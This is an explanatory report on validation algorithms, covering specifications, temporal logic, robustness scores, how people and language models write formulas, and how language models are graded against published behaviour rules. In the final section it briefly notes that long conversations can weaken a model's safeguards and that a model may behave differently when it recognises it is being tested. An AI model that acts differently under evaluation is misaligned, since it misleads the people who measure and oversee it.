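# Validation algorithms: how a system is checked against a specification, and what each result establishes

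## What goes into a validation algorithm and what comes out

A validation algorithm is a procedure for comparing what a system does with a statement of what it should do. Engineers apply them to aircraft collision avoidance, driver assistance, medical devices and, increasingly, controllers that contain neural networks. Some search for a run in which the system misbehaves, while others estimate how often it will misbehave or prove that it never can. Machine learning has made this work more urgent. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that neural-network controllers have become very popular but often lack certification and can cause unpredictable or unsafe behaviour.

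### The parts of the problem

The *system under test* is the controller, program or model that someone wants to check. The check often has to include its surroundings. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a requirement that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. Checking the vehicle alone isn't enough, because whether a collision happens also depends on the pedestrians.

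A *disturbance* is anything outside the system's control that affects its behaviour. The Stanford AI Lab lists sensor noise, the actions of other agents and the weather as disturbances for a car or an aircraft. For a chatbot, a user's message is a disturbance. Each run under a particular sequence of disturbances produces a *trajectory*, the record of the states or events in that run.

The *specification* states what the system should and should not do. It may be written in ordinary language. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) defines a *formal* specification as one written in a notation with a formal syntax and semantics, so that every well-formed sentence has a fixed mathematical meaning. The usual notation for behaviour over time is temporal logic, a family of languages with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

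Writing a good specification can be harder than checking a system against it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suspect that a formal specification may be impossible to write for some components like the one that tells humans from other objects in a self-driving car. They advise specifying the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring that it keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement doesn't mention image recognition, but the car still violates it if a recognition error brings it too close to someone.

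With these parts in hand the problem fits on one line. Let w stand for a whole sequence of disturbances, W for the set of sequences that can occur, and f for the system together with its surroundings, which turn w into a trajectory f(w). The question is then:

Does f(w) satisfy the specification for every w in W?

Corso and colleagues write the same map as s = f(x). This report uses w instead of x because x later stands for a car's position. In this set-up, the system and its environment stay fixed, and only the disturbances vary. A program that makes random choices also fits this set-up if its random draws count as disturbances.

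A *counterexample* is a concrete run that violates the specification. One counterexample is enough to show that a system fails its specification, whereas showing that the system satisfies it requires covering all of W. Counterexamples are most straightforward for what logicians call safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens. A finite recording without that event proves little, because the event may still happen later, so Corso and colleagues note that showing a violation takes a formal argument. Adding a deadline removes this difficulty. If a car must reach its destination within an hour and has not arrived by then, it has violated the specification.

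The question is hard to answer for two reasons. The first is the number of sequences. If each time step allowed only ten different disturbances, a run of twenty steps would have 10²⁰ possible sequences, and real disturbances vary continuously. The second is the difficulty of deciding what belongs in W. Seshia and colleagues observe that in the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, engineers could safely assume an environment that does more than the real one would. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they expect the same approach to produce so many spurious failures that the results become useless. They also doubt that anyone could list all the variables that matter there. If W is too small, the check leaves out failures that can really happen.

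Sometimes the engineer also has a probability model, which gives the likelihood of each disturbance. The engineer can then ask how often the system fails, and the answer is a failure probability rather than a yes or no.

### Verification and validation

Engineers usually distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) makes the same distinction for software. There, verification compares two descriptions, such as a design and the code that implements it, while validation compares a description or a running system with people's actual needs, which necessarily involves human judgement. A specification is only a proposed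 solution to a problem, and the people who write specifications make mistakes.

By that standard, almost everything an algorithm can do is verification, since it can check a system only against the written specification. But *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter on safety-related software, quotes the international standard IEC 61508, which defines validation as demonstrating that a system meets its safety requirements specification in all respects. Corso and colleagues also use "validation", to stress that their methods test full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions. *Verification and Validation of Systems in which AI is a Key Element*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, keeps the existing high-level definitions of both words for these AI systems.

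This report uses *validation* in the broad sense, to mean any check of a system against a specification. *Verification* is validation that aims at a proof, and a *verifier* is a program that attempts one.

The broad sense makes the older distinction easy to forget. The chapter on safety-related software criticizes the standards for having no word for a system that fulfils its requirements specification but behaves badly in circumstances the specification didn't cover. For example, suppose a car must stay within 2.5 metres of the centre of its lane. If it drives for an hour at 2.4 metres, it passes every check against that limit, but its passengers will feel unsafe. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) notes that guarantees hold with respect to the given specification. People still have to judge whether that specification was the right one.

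### Black-box and white-box methods

Validation methods differ in how much access they need to the system's internals. A *black-box* method uses only the disturbances it feeds into the system and the trajectory that results. A *white-box* method also uses the internals, such as equations of motion, source code or neural network weights. A *gray-box* method has access to only some of them.

A validation algorithm can work with very little access to the simulator. In aviation work described by the Stanford AI Lab, Ritchie Lee and colleagues searched for failures of an aircraft collision avoidance system without seeing the simulator's state. They could control only the seed of its random-number generator, which determines the random events in a run. This arrangement may suit an organisation that wants outsiders to test its product without learning how it works. Other black-box methods need somewhat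 more access, such as the ability to put the simulator into a chosen state and advance it by one time step.

White-box methods require more than black-box methods but support stronger conclusions, because having the system's equations lets someone reason about infinitely many runs at once instead of observing them one at a time. They are hard to scale, since a proof has to account for every possible execution, which takes a great deal of computation as systems grow. In 2020, Corso and colleagues judged that small neural networks were within reach of such analysis but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large. They concluded that black-box validation is often the only feasible option for large systems.

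The labels describe what the method can access and how tractable the system is, more than any fixed property of the system. An engineer who has the complete source code of a flight controller may still treat the controller as a black box because the code does not help the search.

### True, false and unknown

A verifier takes a system and a property and can return true, false or unknown. According to Seshia and colleagues, a false result typically comes with a counterexample, and some tools attach a proof or certificate to a true result.

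A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a false property is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property. Neither guarantee is very useful alone, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that always returned "true" would be complete.

Alan Turing's work rules out a checker that is sound and complete for all programs and always answers in finite time. Turing proved that no program can determine, for an arbitrary program and input, whether that program eventually halts. Pezzè and Young explain that an infallible checker for almost any interesting property of program behaviour would also solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. Turing's theorem guarantees only that each technique will fail on at least one program, but they add that failure is common in practice. The theorem does not apply to restricted classes of systems, and some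 verifiers for such classes are both sound and complete.

Since some inaccuracy is unavoidable in general, the practical choice concerns its direction. Pezzè and Young call a technique *optimistic* if it may accept a faulty program and *pessimistic* if it may fail to accept a correct one. Testing is the standard optimistic technique. "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969. Testing every possible input would amount to a proof, but the numbers are forbidding even for a function that merely adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and at one test per nanosecond the job would take nearly 600 years. (Pezzè and Young arrive at 30,000 years, because they put 2⁶⁴ at about 10²¹.)

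Strictly speaking, a search that finds no failure returns "unknown", and a user who treats this as "true" is making an optimistic choice. The Stanford AI Lab lists how much confidence such a search deserves as one of the field's unsolved questions. A failure that the search does find is much easier to confirm, since anyone with the same simulator can replay it.

Pessimistic techniques err by raising false alarms, and soundness does not limit how many. For example, a Java program should give a variable a value before using it, but no compiler can decide in general whether a given path through the code will ever run. Java's designers therefore required every path to set the variable, even paths the program could never take, because a compiler can check this stricter property. The compiler rejects some harmless programs as a result, but programmers tolerate this because the repair is easy. Hundreds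 of false alarms about a flight controller would be harder to tolerate. Pezzè and Young warn that people can pick real faults out of a list with a few spurious entries, but cannot cope with a long list of mostly spurious ones.

The literature does not always use "sound" in this sense. In a tool built to detect faults, "true" may mean "there is a fault here", and "sound" then means that the tool raises no false alarms. A reader has to find out which statement the soundness claim covers before relying on it.

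### Four kinds of result

Validation methods produce results of four kinds, which answer different questions and demand different information.

| Result | Question it answers | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|
| Failure analysis | Which disturbances make the system fail, and how often does it fail? | The ability to run the system or a simulator of it; for a failure rate, also a probability model of the disturbances |
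| Formal guarantee | Does the specification hold for every allowed disturbance? | A mathematical model of the system and a definite set of allowed disturbances |
| Explanation | Why did the system behave as it did? | Recorded runs, usually including a failure, and either the ability to rerun them with changes or access to the internals |
| Runtime assurance | Is the specification still holding in the run now in progress? | Live measurements of the quantities in the specification, and a safe fallback if something is to happen when it fails |

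Validation methods do different jobs largely because they require different inputs. Failure analysis can begin as soon as a simulator exists, whereas a formal guarantee requires someone to first write down a model and justify it. Runtime assurance can work with the least knowledge of the system's internals, but it starts only once the system is running.

Other sources divide the field differently. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* also lists four approaches, but it has no separate category for explanation and includes synthesis, the automatic construction of a system that meets its specification from the start. The table omits synthesis because validation examines an existing system. A draft specification on AI systems from the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) groups formal methods, simulation and evaluation as "analysis", which it presents as a complement to ordinary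 testing.

These methods developed in separate fields, including control engineering, logic, statistics and machine learning. *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), an MIT Press textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, brings them into one framework. Three of the four had worked on the 2020 survey, which excluded proofs. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book first puts validation problems into a common structure, then covers failure search, failure probability, formal methods, explainability and runtime monitoring.

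*Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon talk based on the book, uses a common structure to apply several methods to one system. In this system, two aircraft are on a collision course, and a run of observation errors may mislead the controller that should keep them apart. The talk specifies safe behaviour, searches for rare failures, estimates their probability and then computes the reachable set, which contains all the states the aircraft can get into. Computing the reachable set requires the errors to stay within fixed bounds, whereas estimating the probability requires knowing how likely each error is. Different results for the same system can therefore rest on different assumptions about the disturbances.

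### The lane example

A much smaller system makes the same comparison possible with pencil and paper. A car drives along a straight lane, and x(t) is its offset from the lane centre at time step t, in metres, with positive values to the right. It starts in the centre, and a simple steering rule corrects half of the current offset at every step while the outside world adds a push w(t):

x(0) = 0

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t)

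Suppose the first push is 1 metre and the air is still afterwards. The offsets are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, as the car drifts back to the centre.

The specification is that x(t) must never exceed 2.5 metres. It covers only the right-hand side, to keep the arithmetic short. The system under test is the car with its steering rule, the disturbance is the sequence of pushes w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on, and the trajectory is the resulting sequence of offsets. A counterexample would be a possible sequence of pushes that takes the car past 2.5 metres. The example works for both white-box methods, which may use the equation, and black-box methods, which get only a routine that accepts pushes and returns offsets.

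What remains is to say which pushes can occur. There are three alternative assumptions:

- **Assumption A:** every push has a size of at most 1 metre, in either direction.
- **Assumption B:** every push has a size of at most 1.5 metres, in either direction.
- **Assumption C:** the pushes are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 metres.

A and B set limits on the pushes but assign no likelihoods. Both allow a full-size push to the right at every step, just as they allow any other sequence within the limits. C assigns likelihoods but sets no limit. About 95 per cent of its pushes are smaller than 1 metre, but a normal distribution has no largest value, so under C it makes sense to ask how often the car leaves its limit within a run of some stated length. C also assumes that the pushes are independent. A steady crosswind that pushes the car the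 same way for many steps can therefore satisfy A but violate C, and only measurements on a real road could show which assumption holds there.

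## Turning a requirement into a formula that can be scored

Most validation algorithms have to judge thousands of trajectories, so they need the requirement in a form that a program can evaluate exactly. A temporal logic formula gives an exact yes or no for each trajectory, and a robustness score computed from the same formula measures how close the trajectory came to failing. A car that stops 10 centimetres short of its limit, for example, was much closer to failing than one that never left the lane centre, and a search for failures can use that information.

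### Always, eventually and until

Ordinary logic combines statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", but has no way to speak of earlier and later. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using a logic with operators for time to reason about programs. In *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, a formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states. Four operators do most of the work:

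- **Always p** (written G p or □p): p is true now and at every later step.
- **Eventually p** (F p or ◇p): p is true now or at some later step.
- **Next p** (X p): p is true at the next step.
- **p until q** (p U q): q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

"Until" causes the most trouble. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) use the example "not(cookie) until homework-done" in *Eventually, Understanding*. This formula is stricter than the household rule it resembles because it requires the homework to be done at some point. A child who never does the homework violates it, even if the child never eats a cookie. A variant called *weak until* drops this requirement. The formula with ordinary *until* is also looser than many people expect, because it places no condition on what happens after the homework is done, so the child may go on refusing cookies for ever.

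A program can evaluate "p until q" one step at a time, because the formula is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and the formula is true at the next step. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (Yu, Lee and Bae, 2026) describes this unfolding as the basis of the standard checking methods for LTL.

### Adding numbers and deadlines

The basic statements of LTL are simply true or false, like "homework-done". A car's offset is a number, and many requirements have a time limit. *Signal temporal logic*, or STL, handles both. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is any function that computes a number from the current state, and its operators carry a time window [a,b]. The whole grammar fits on one line:

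φ ::= true | h(x) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ₁ and φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

A formula takes one of these five forms, and each φ on the right can be any formula. The window [a,b] means that φ₂ must be true at some point between a and b time units from now. The other operators are abbreviations. F[a,b] φ stands for "true U[a,b] φ", and G[a,b] φ stands for "not F[a,b] not φ", since something is always true if it is never false.

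For the first three steps of the lane example, the specification becomes

G[0,3] (2.5 − x ≥ 0)

and the full specification has the window [0,∞). Corso and colleagues give a second example from aviation, where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft in feet:

G[0,∞) not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100)

The formula rules out a near mid-air collision, which occurs when two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same time. One aircraft may therefore pass directly above another if the vertical distance is large enough, and two aircraft may fly at the same height if the horizontal distance is large enough.

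Operators can also be nested. Yu and colleagues model a heart cell with a pacemaker and write G[1,5] (u ≥ 4 → F[8,10] u ≤ 2), where u is an electrical quantity. Whenever u is at least 4 between seconds 1 and 5, it must be at most 2 at some moment 8 to 10 seconds later. Checking this formula can require 15 seconds of recording, even though the outer window ends at second 5.

The definition of "until" varies slightly between tools. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a system for translating English into STL, interprets "φ₁ until φ₂" as requiring φ₁ to hold only up to the moment φ₂ becomes true, whereas Yu and colleagues also require φ₁ to hold at that moment. If a driver must hold the brake until the car is stationary, letting go at the exact moment the car stops satisfies the rule under *ReasonSTL*'s definition but violates it under Yu and colleagues' definition.

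### The robustness score

The *robustness score* replaces true and false by a number. A positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative one that it violates it, while the size of the number indicates by how much. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, list the standard rules, which build the score of a formula from the scores of its parts:

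| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | the value of h at time t |
| not φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of the two scores |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest score of φ between t+a and t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest score of φ between t+a and t+b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | for each moment s between t+a and t+b, the smaller of φ₂'s score at s and φ₁'s lowest score from t to s; then the largest of these results |

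The score of an "and" is the lower of its two parts' scores. "Always" is scored as an "and" over every moment, so it gets the lowest score from any moment, while "eventually" is scored as an "or" over every moment and gets the highest.

If a gust pushes the car 1.5 metres to the right at each of three steps, as Assumption B allows, the score is as follows.

| Step | Offset x | Margin 2.5 − x |
|---|---|---|
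| 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 2.25 + 1.5 = 2.625 | −0.125 |

The margin at the start is 2.5 metres, and after two steps the score is still positive, at 0.25 metres. The smallest margin in the run is −0.125 metres, so this is the run's robustness score. The car has violated the specification by 12.5 centimetres.

The score for "eventually" is the largest margin instead. After a single push of 1 metre, the car's offsets are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the requirement is that the car return to an offset of 0.3 metres or less within these three steps, the margins are −0.7, −0.2 and 0.05, so the score is 0.05.

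In the aircraft formula, the rules for "not" and "and" make the score at each moment the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100. When the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically, these values are −50 and −10. The score is therefore −10, and ten more feet of vertical separation would have avoided the violation.

A score depends on the time window as well as the limit. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. At full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at second 20 and scores about −0.2. If the driver eases off earlier, it peaks at 119.6 within the window and scores about 0.4, even though it passes 120 shortly afterwards. The score also doesn't measure how long a violation lasts, so a lane car that is 12.5 centimetres over the limit for one step gets the same score as one that stays there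 for an hour.

Search algorithms look for failures by making this number as small as they can.

### Safety and liveness

If a run violates a *safety* property, there is a moment after which nothing can repair the violation. Once the lane car has been at 2.625 metres, it has broken the rule, even if it drives perfectly from then on. Every finite run can be continued so that it satisfies a *liveness* property, so no recording can refute the requirement that the car eventually return to within 10 centimetres of the centre.

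In STL, a time window sets the deadline that removes this difficulty. Corso and colleagues give the example F[0,100] (d_goal < 10), which requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. "Until" without a deadline combines a safety requirement with a liveness requirement. Eating a cookie before the homework is done violates the household rule at once, but no finite record can show that the homework will never get done.

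Some tools instead use a version of LTL for finite sequences, in which "eventually" means "before the record ends". Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of a philosopher who must eat ice cream before it melts whenever she wants some. If the record ends when the ice cream melts, the formula is "always, if she wants to eat, she eventually eats". This works only if the record ends at a meaningful point. If a test drive ends only because the disk was full, every unfinished manoeuvre is counted as a failure.

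### Requirements about sets of runs

A formula in LTL or STL is evaluated on one trajectory at a time, but some important requirements can only be checked by comparing trajectories. Suppose a bank requires its lending program to treat men and women equally. The record of one woman's rejected application cannot show a violation, because the program might also have rejected a man with the same income and debts. Checking this requires a second run in which only the applicant's sex is different.

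Secrecy works the same way. If a login program takes 3 milliseconds to reject a wrong password, that time alone reveals nothing about the password. But if it takes 4 milliseconds whenever the first letter is right, an attacker can compare runs and work out the password letter by letter. Computer scientists call such requirements *hyperproperties*, which are conditions on the set of runs a system can produce.

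In both examples a counterexample consists of two runs, so engineers can often run two copies of the system side by side, treat the joint record as one trajectory, and use ordinary tools. The formula for the bank would then be "if the two applications agree in everything except sex, the two decisions agree". This doesn't work for every hyperproperty. If the lane car may leave its limit in at most one run in a thousand under Assumption C, one or two runs can't violate the requirement, and the engineer has to estimate a failure probability.

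### How a formula goes wrong

The sign of the score is reliable, but its size can mislead when a formula mixes different quantities. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate it. Two aircraft that are 3,000 feet apart horizontally score 2,500 at that moment, whether they are 300 feet apart vertically or 50, so bringing them to the same height doesn't change the score that guides the search. Dividing each margin by its own limit helps. When the aircraft are 600 feet apart horizontally and 140 feet apart vertically, the raw margins are 100 and 40, but the scaled ones are 0.2 and 0.4, so the vertical distance now decides the score. The aircraft rule supplies limits to divide by, but Corso and colleagues note that scaling generally requires knowing the range of each variable, which the engineer may not know in advance.

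A large violation can also produce a score close to zero. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) examines the rule that if the throttle is between 0 and 100 per cent and the brake torque is within its normal range, a car's engine must not exceed 4,650 revolutions per minute. In one run the engine exceeds this limit by about 115 revolutions per minute, yet the score is only −3.69. An "if ... then" rule is true when its condition is false or its consequence is true, so its score is the larger of the margins for those two cases. Here the margin for the consequence being true is about −115, while the margin for the condition being false is −3.69, because the throttle stood at 96.31 per cent, 3.69 points inside the edge of its range.

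The same feature of "if ... then" makes *vacuous satisfaction* possible, in which a rule is true only because its condition never occurs. Take the rule that whenever the lane car is more than 2 metres off centre, it must be back below 1 metre within two steps. The run with offsets 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 satisfies this rule with a score of 1.0, which is the smallest distance between the car and the 2-metre mark. The car never went beyond 2 metres, so the run provides no evidence about how it recovers from there.

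A formula can also be vacuously true in exactly the cases that the requirement was meant to prohibit. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked language models to formalise a requirement that allows manual override except under two special conditions. One model's formula amounted to "always, if automatic control is selected and neither condition is active, manual override is permitted next". When either condition is active, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true even if the system permits the override.

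Leaving out a single word can make a formula fail to express the requirement. Without "always", the lane formula is 2.5 − x ≥ 0, which LTL and STL evaluate only at the first moment. The car starts in the centre, so every run scores 2.5, including the one that ended at 2.625 metres. A proof of this formula would be correct, but it would establish only that the car starts within the limit, not that it stays there.

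### How well people read and write formulas

Leaving out "always" is a common mistake. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students on a university logic course and researchers who already knew LTL. Participants described short formulas in English and wrote formulas for English sentences, mostly about a panel with three coloured lights. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later ran similar surveys on other groups, partly with the finite version of LTL. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

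| Group | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study: 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| Earlier study: 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| Earlier study: 11 logic students, interviewed | 24% | 47% |
| Later study: students taught both versions of LTL, two year groups | 16% in both | 21% and 25% |
| Later study: 24 participants, mostly from a research symposium on the finite version | 20% | 34% |
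| Later study: engineering students, before and after a lecture on LTL | 48% and 39% | 66% and 63% |

The questions differed between surveys, so the rows can't be used to rank the groups. But every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them, and an engineer has to write the formula first. In the earlier study, the most common writing error was leaving out "always", and about half of the 57 students believed that "p until q" could be true even if q never happened.

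People also have to judge whether a formula rules out everything it should. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a starting position in a capture-the-flag game and an STL specification for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. The possible answers were valid, invalid because no plan could meet the specification, and invalid because some plan that met it would lose.

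On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They leaned towards approval, so they were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

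Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's performance by having them work through examples. The 55 participants chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Those who had to draw paths that satisfied the formula before answering took nearly twice as long as the control group and got 66 or 67 per cent right, depending on whether the software checked their paths. The control group got 62 per cent right, and the difference was not significant. When the software gave no feedback, about a third of the paths violated the formula.

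Both experiments used an artificial game and many beginners. The task was harder than reading a formula, because participants had to imagine every plan it allowed, but approving a specification also requires this. Computer-generated examples may help more than hand-drawn ones. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example signals for a formula so that its author can compare them with what they had in mind. The researchers used it to refine their own formulas and found it useful despite their background in logic. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people trajectories that only just satisfy the formula, which a program can find by looking for scores slightly above zero. If one of these trajectories looks unacceptable, the formula is wrong.

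### Translating and repairing requirements automatically

Language models can now write a first draft of the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five independent attempts at each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The share of single attempts that were correct ranged from 63 per cent (GPT 5-mini) to 83 per cent (GPT 5.2). All six models date from 2025 and stronger ones have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what is possible now.

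The models often formalised long requirements correctly when the structure was explicit, but only 17 per cent of their attempts at the manual-override rule were correct. They also did badly on a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen, because they tended to formalise only half of it. With five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements. Someone still has to pick out the correct formula, and the experiments on human readers give little reason to think that this is easy.

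Another approach uses a language model for only part of the translation. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) presents Req2LTL, in which a language model breaks the sentence into a hierarchy of conditions and time relations, and fixed rules then turn the hierarchy into LTL. Every formula it produced was grammatical, and 88.4 per cent were accurate. The inaccurate formulas are dangerous because a checking tool will still accept them.

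Software can also change a requirement that the system violates. Babikian and colleagues' method takes a set of recorded runs and a rule that some of them break, then searches for a similar rule that all of them satisfy. They tested seven versions of the method on 12 requirements from six case studies. For the engine rule, one repair raises the limit from 4,650 to 4,800 revolutions per minute. Another narrows the condition so that the rule no longer applies, and is therefore vacuously true, during the seconds when the engine was too fast. A limit of 46,500 would also fit the recordings but would rule out almost nothing. The method therefore also rates candidates on how close they stay to the original rule and whether their conditions occur in the recordings.

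Babikian and colleagues assume that an engineer has already decided that the requirement, not the system, is at fault. If the engineer is wrong, the repaired requirement will permit a fault in the engine.

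## Checking against rules written in ordinary language

Many specifications never become formulas. Companies that build language models publish long documents in plain English about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The Model Spec isn't a formal specification in the mathematical sense, although OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a formal framework. The validation problem still has the same parts. The language model is the system under test, the user's messages are the disturbance, and the conversation is the trajectory. But no program can compute a robustness score for a rule like "be kind". A person or another language model has to read the conversation and decide whether the system under test broke the rule, and that decision can be wrong.

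### From a document to a verdict

The usual procedure is to split the document into testable statements, write scenarios to which each statement applies, collect the model's responses and grade them. Every step involves choices that affect the result.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 language models against rules that developers had published. It divided OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025 into 46 statements. OpenAI's own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), covers 225 clauses of a later version. The text had changed in between, but much of the difference in number probably comes from how finely each team divided it. A long statement may contain several demands, so a response can meet one and break another. A short clause is easier to grade but may have lost an exception that stood next to it in the document. Because Anthropic and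 Google had published only brief principles, Ahmed and colleagues expanded the wording and wrote examples of good and bad responses, so the graders partly applied rules that neither company had written.

To find scenarios, Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 invent situations, turn them into test messages, answer the messages and score the answers from 1 to 5. They used the scores to guide the next round of the search. They then kept 20 messages per statement, with scores spread evenly over the scale, so that the test would provoke both good and bad responses. Guo and Wolfe instead used 596 mostly simple, everyday conversations. Models such as GPT-5 helped to write them, and at least one researcher reviewed each for realism. Neither set is a random sample of what users ask, so a user cannot infer from either compliance rate how often to expect a violation.

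The results also depend on the conditions under which the model responds. Ahmed and colleagues made each model choose the most probable continuation every time, which leaves out the random variation that ordinary users see. Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that extremely long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards, so a test with short ones may miss violations. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses.

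Graders usually work with a *rubric*, a short statement of what counts as compliance in one scenario. In one of Guo and Wolfe's scenarios, a developer has told the model to answer with a single haiku no matter what, and the user asks for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and gives a score from 1 to 7. It repeats this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Repeating the grading reduces random variation, but it can't correct a misreading that the grader makes every time.

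Guo and Wolfe also tested the rubrics. They wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared the labels with the rubrics' verdicts. When the two differed, the mistake could be in the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the human label, so someone had to check each case.

### The grader as a measuring instrument

A grader that is usually right can still give a badly wrong violation rate. Let p be the true share of responses that violate the rule. The grader's *sensitivity* s is the share of violations that it flags, and its *specificity* c is the share of compliant responses that it passes. The share of all responses that it flags is then

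q = p s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

where p s is the share of correct flags and (1 − p)(1 − c) the share of false ones. Suppose that p = 1%, s = 90% and c = 97%. For 10,000 responses, the result is:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Complies | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The observed rate is 3.87 per cent, almost four times the true one. About 77 per cent of the flags are false, because the 3 per cent of compliant responses that are wrongly flagged outnumber all the violations.

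Solving the equation for p corrects the rate:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 1%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models, and shows that the raw rate can be too high or too low. For the grader in the table, the raw rate is too high when fewer than about 23 per cent of responses violate the rule and too low when more do.

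The correction needs values for s and c, which researchers estimate by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels. When violations are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate. If the researchers in the example estimate it at 98 per cent instead of 97, the corrected rate is 2.1 per cent. If they estimate it at 96, the corrected rate is −0.15 per cent, which is impossible.

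Lee and colleagues therefore report an interval that includes the uncertainty in s and c. It rests on this approximate variance, here written for violation rates:

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

In this formula, n is the number of responses judged only by the grader, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of responses that humans labelled compliant and violating. With n = 10,000 and 200 labels of each kind, the 95 per cent interval is the estimate ± about 2.7 percentage points, so a true rate of 1 per cent is hard to distinguish from zero or 3 per cent. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the term with m₀, so labelling more compliant responses would narrow the interval, while grading a million more responses would hardly change it.

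Using the same 400 human labels on randomly chosen responses instead, without a grader, would give an interval of only about 1 point either side. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader does better than human labels alone, assuming it can judge unlimited responses. By their formula, a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 95 per cent does better only if the violation rate is between about 6 and 94 per cent. If both are below about 85 per cent, it never does. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough to do better, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

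When violations are rare, a grader may therefore be more useful for choosing which responses to review than for estimating how common violations are. In the example, the 387 flagged responses contain 90 violations, whereas 387 randomly chosen responses would contain about four.

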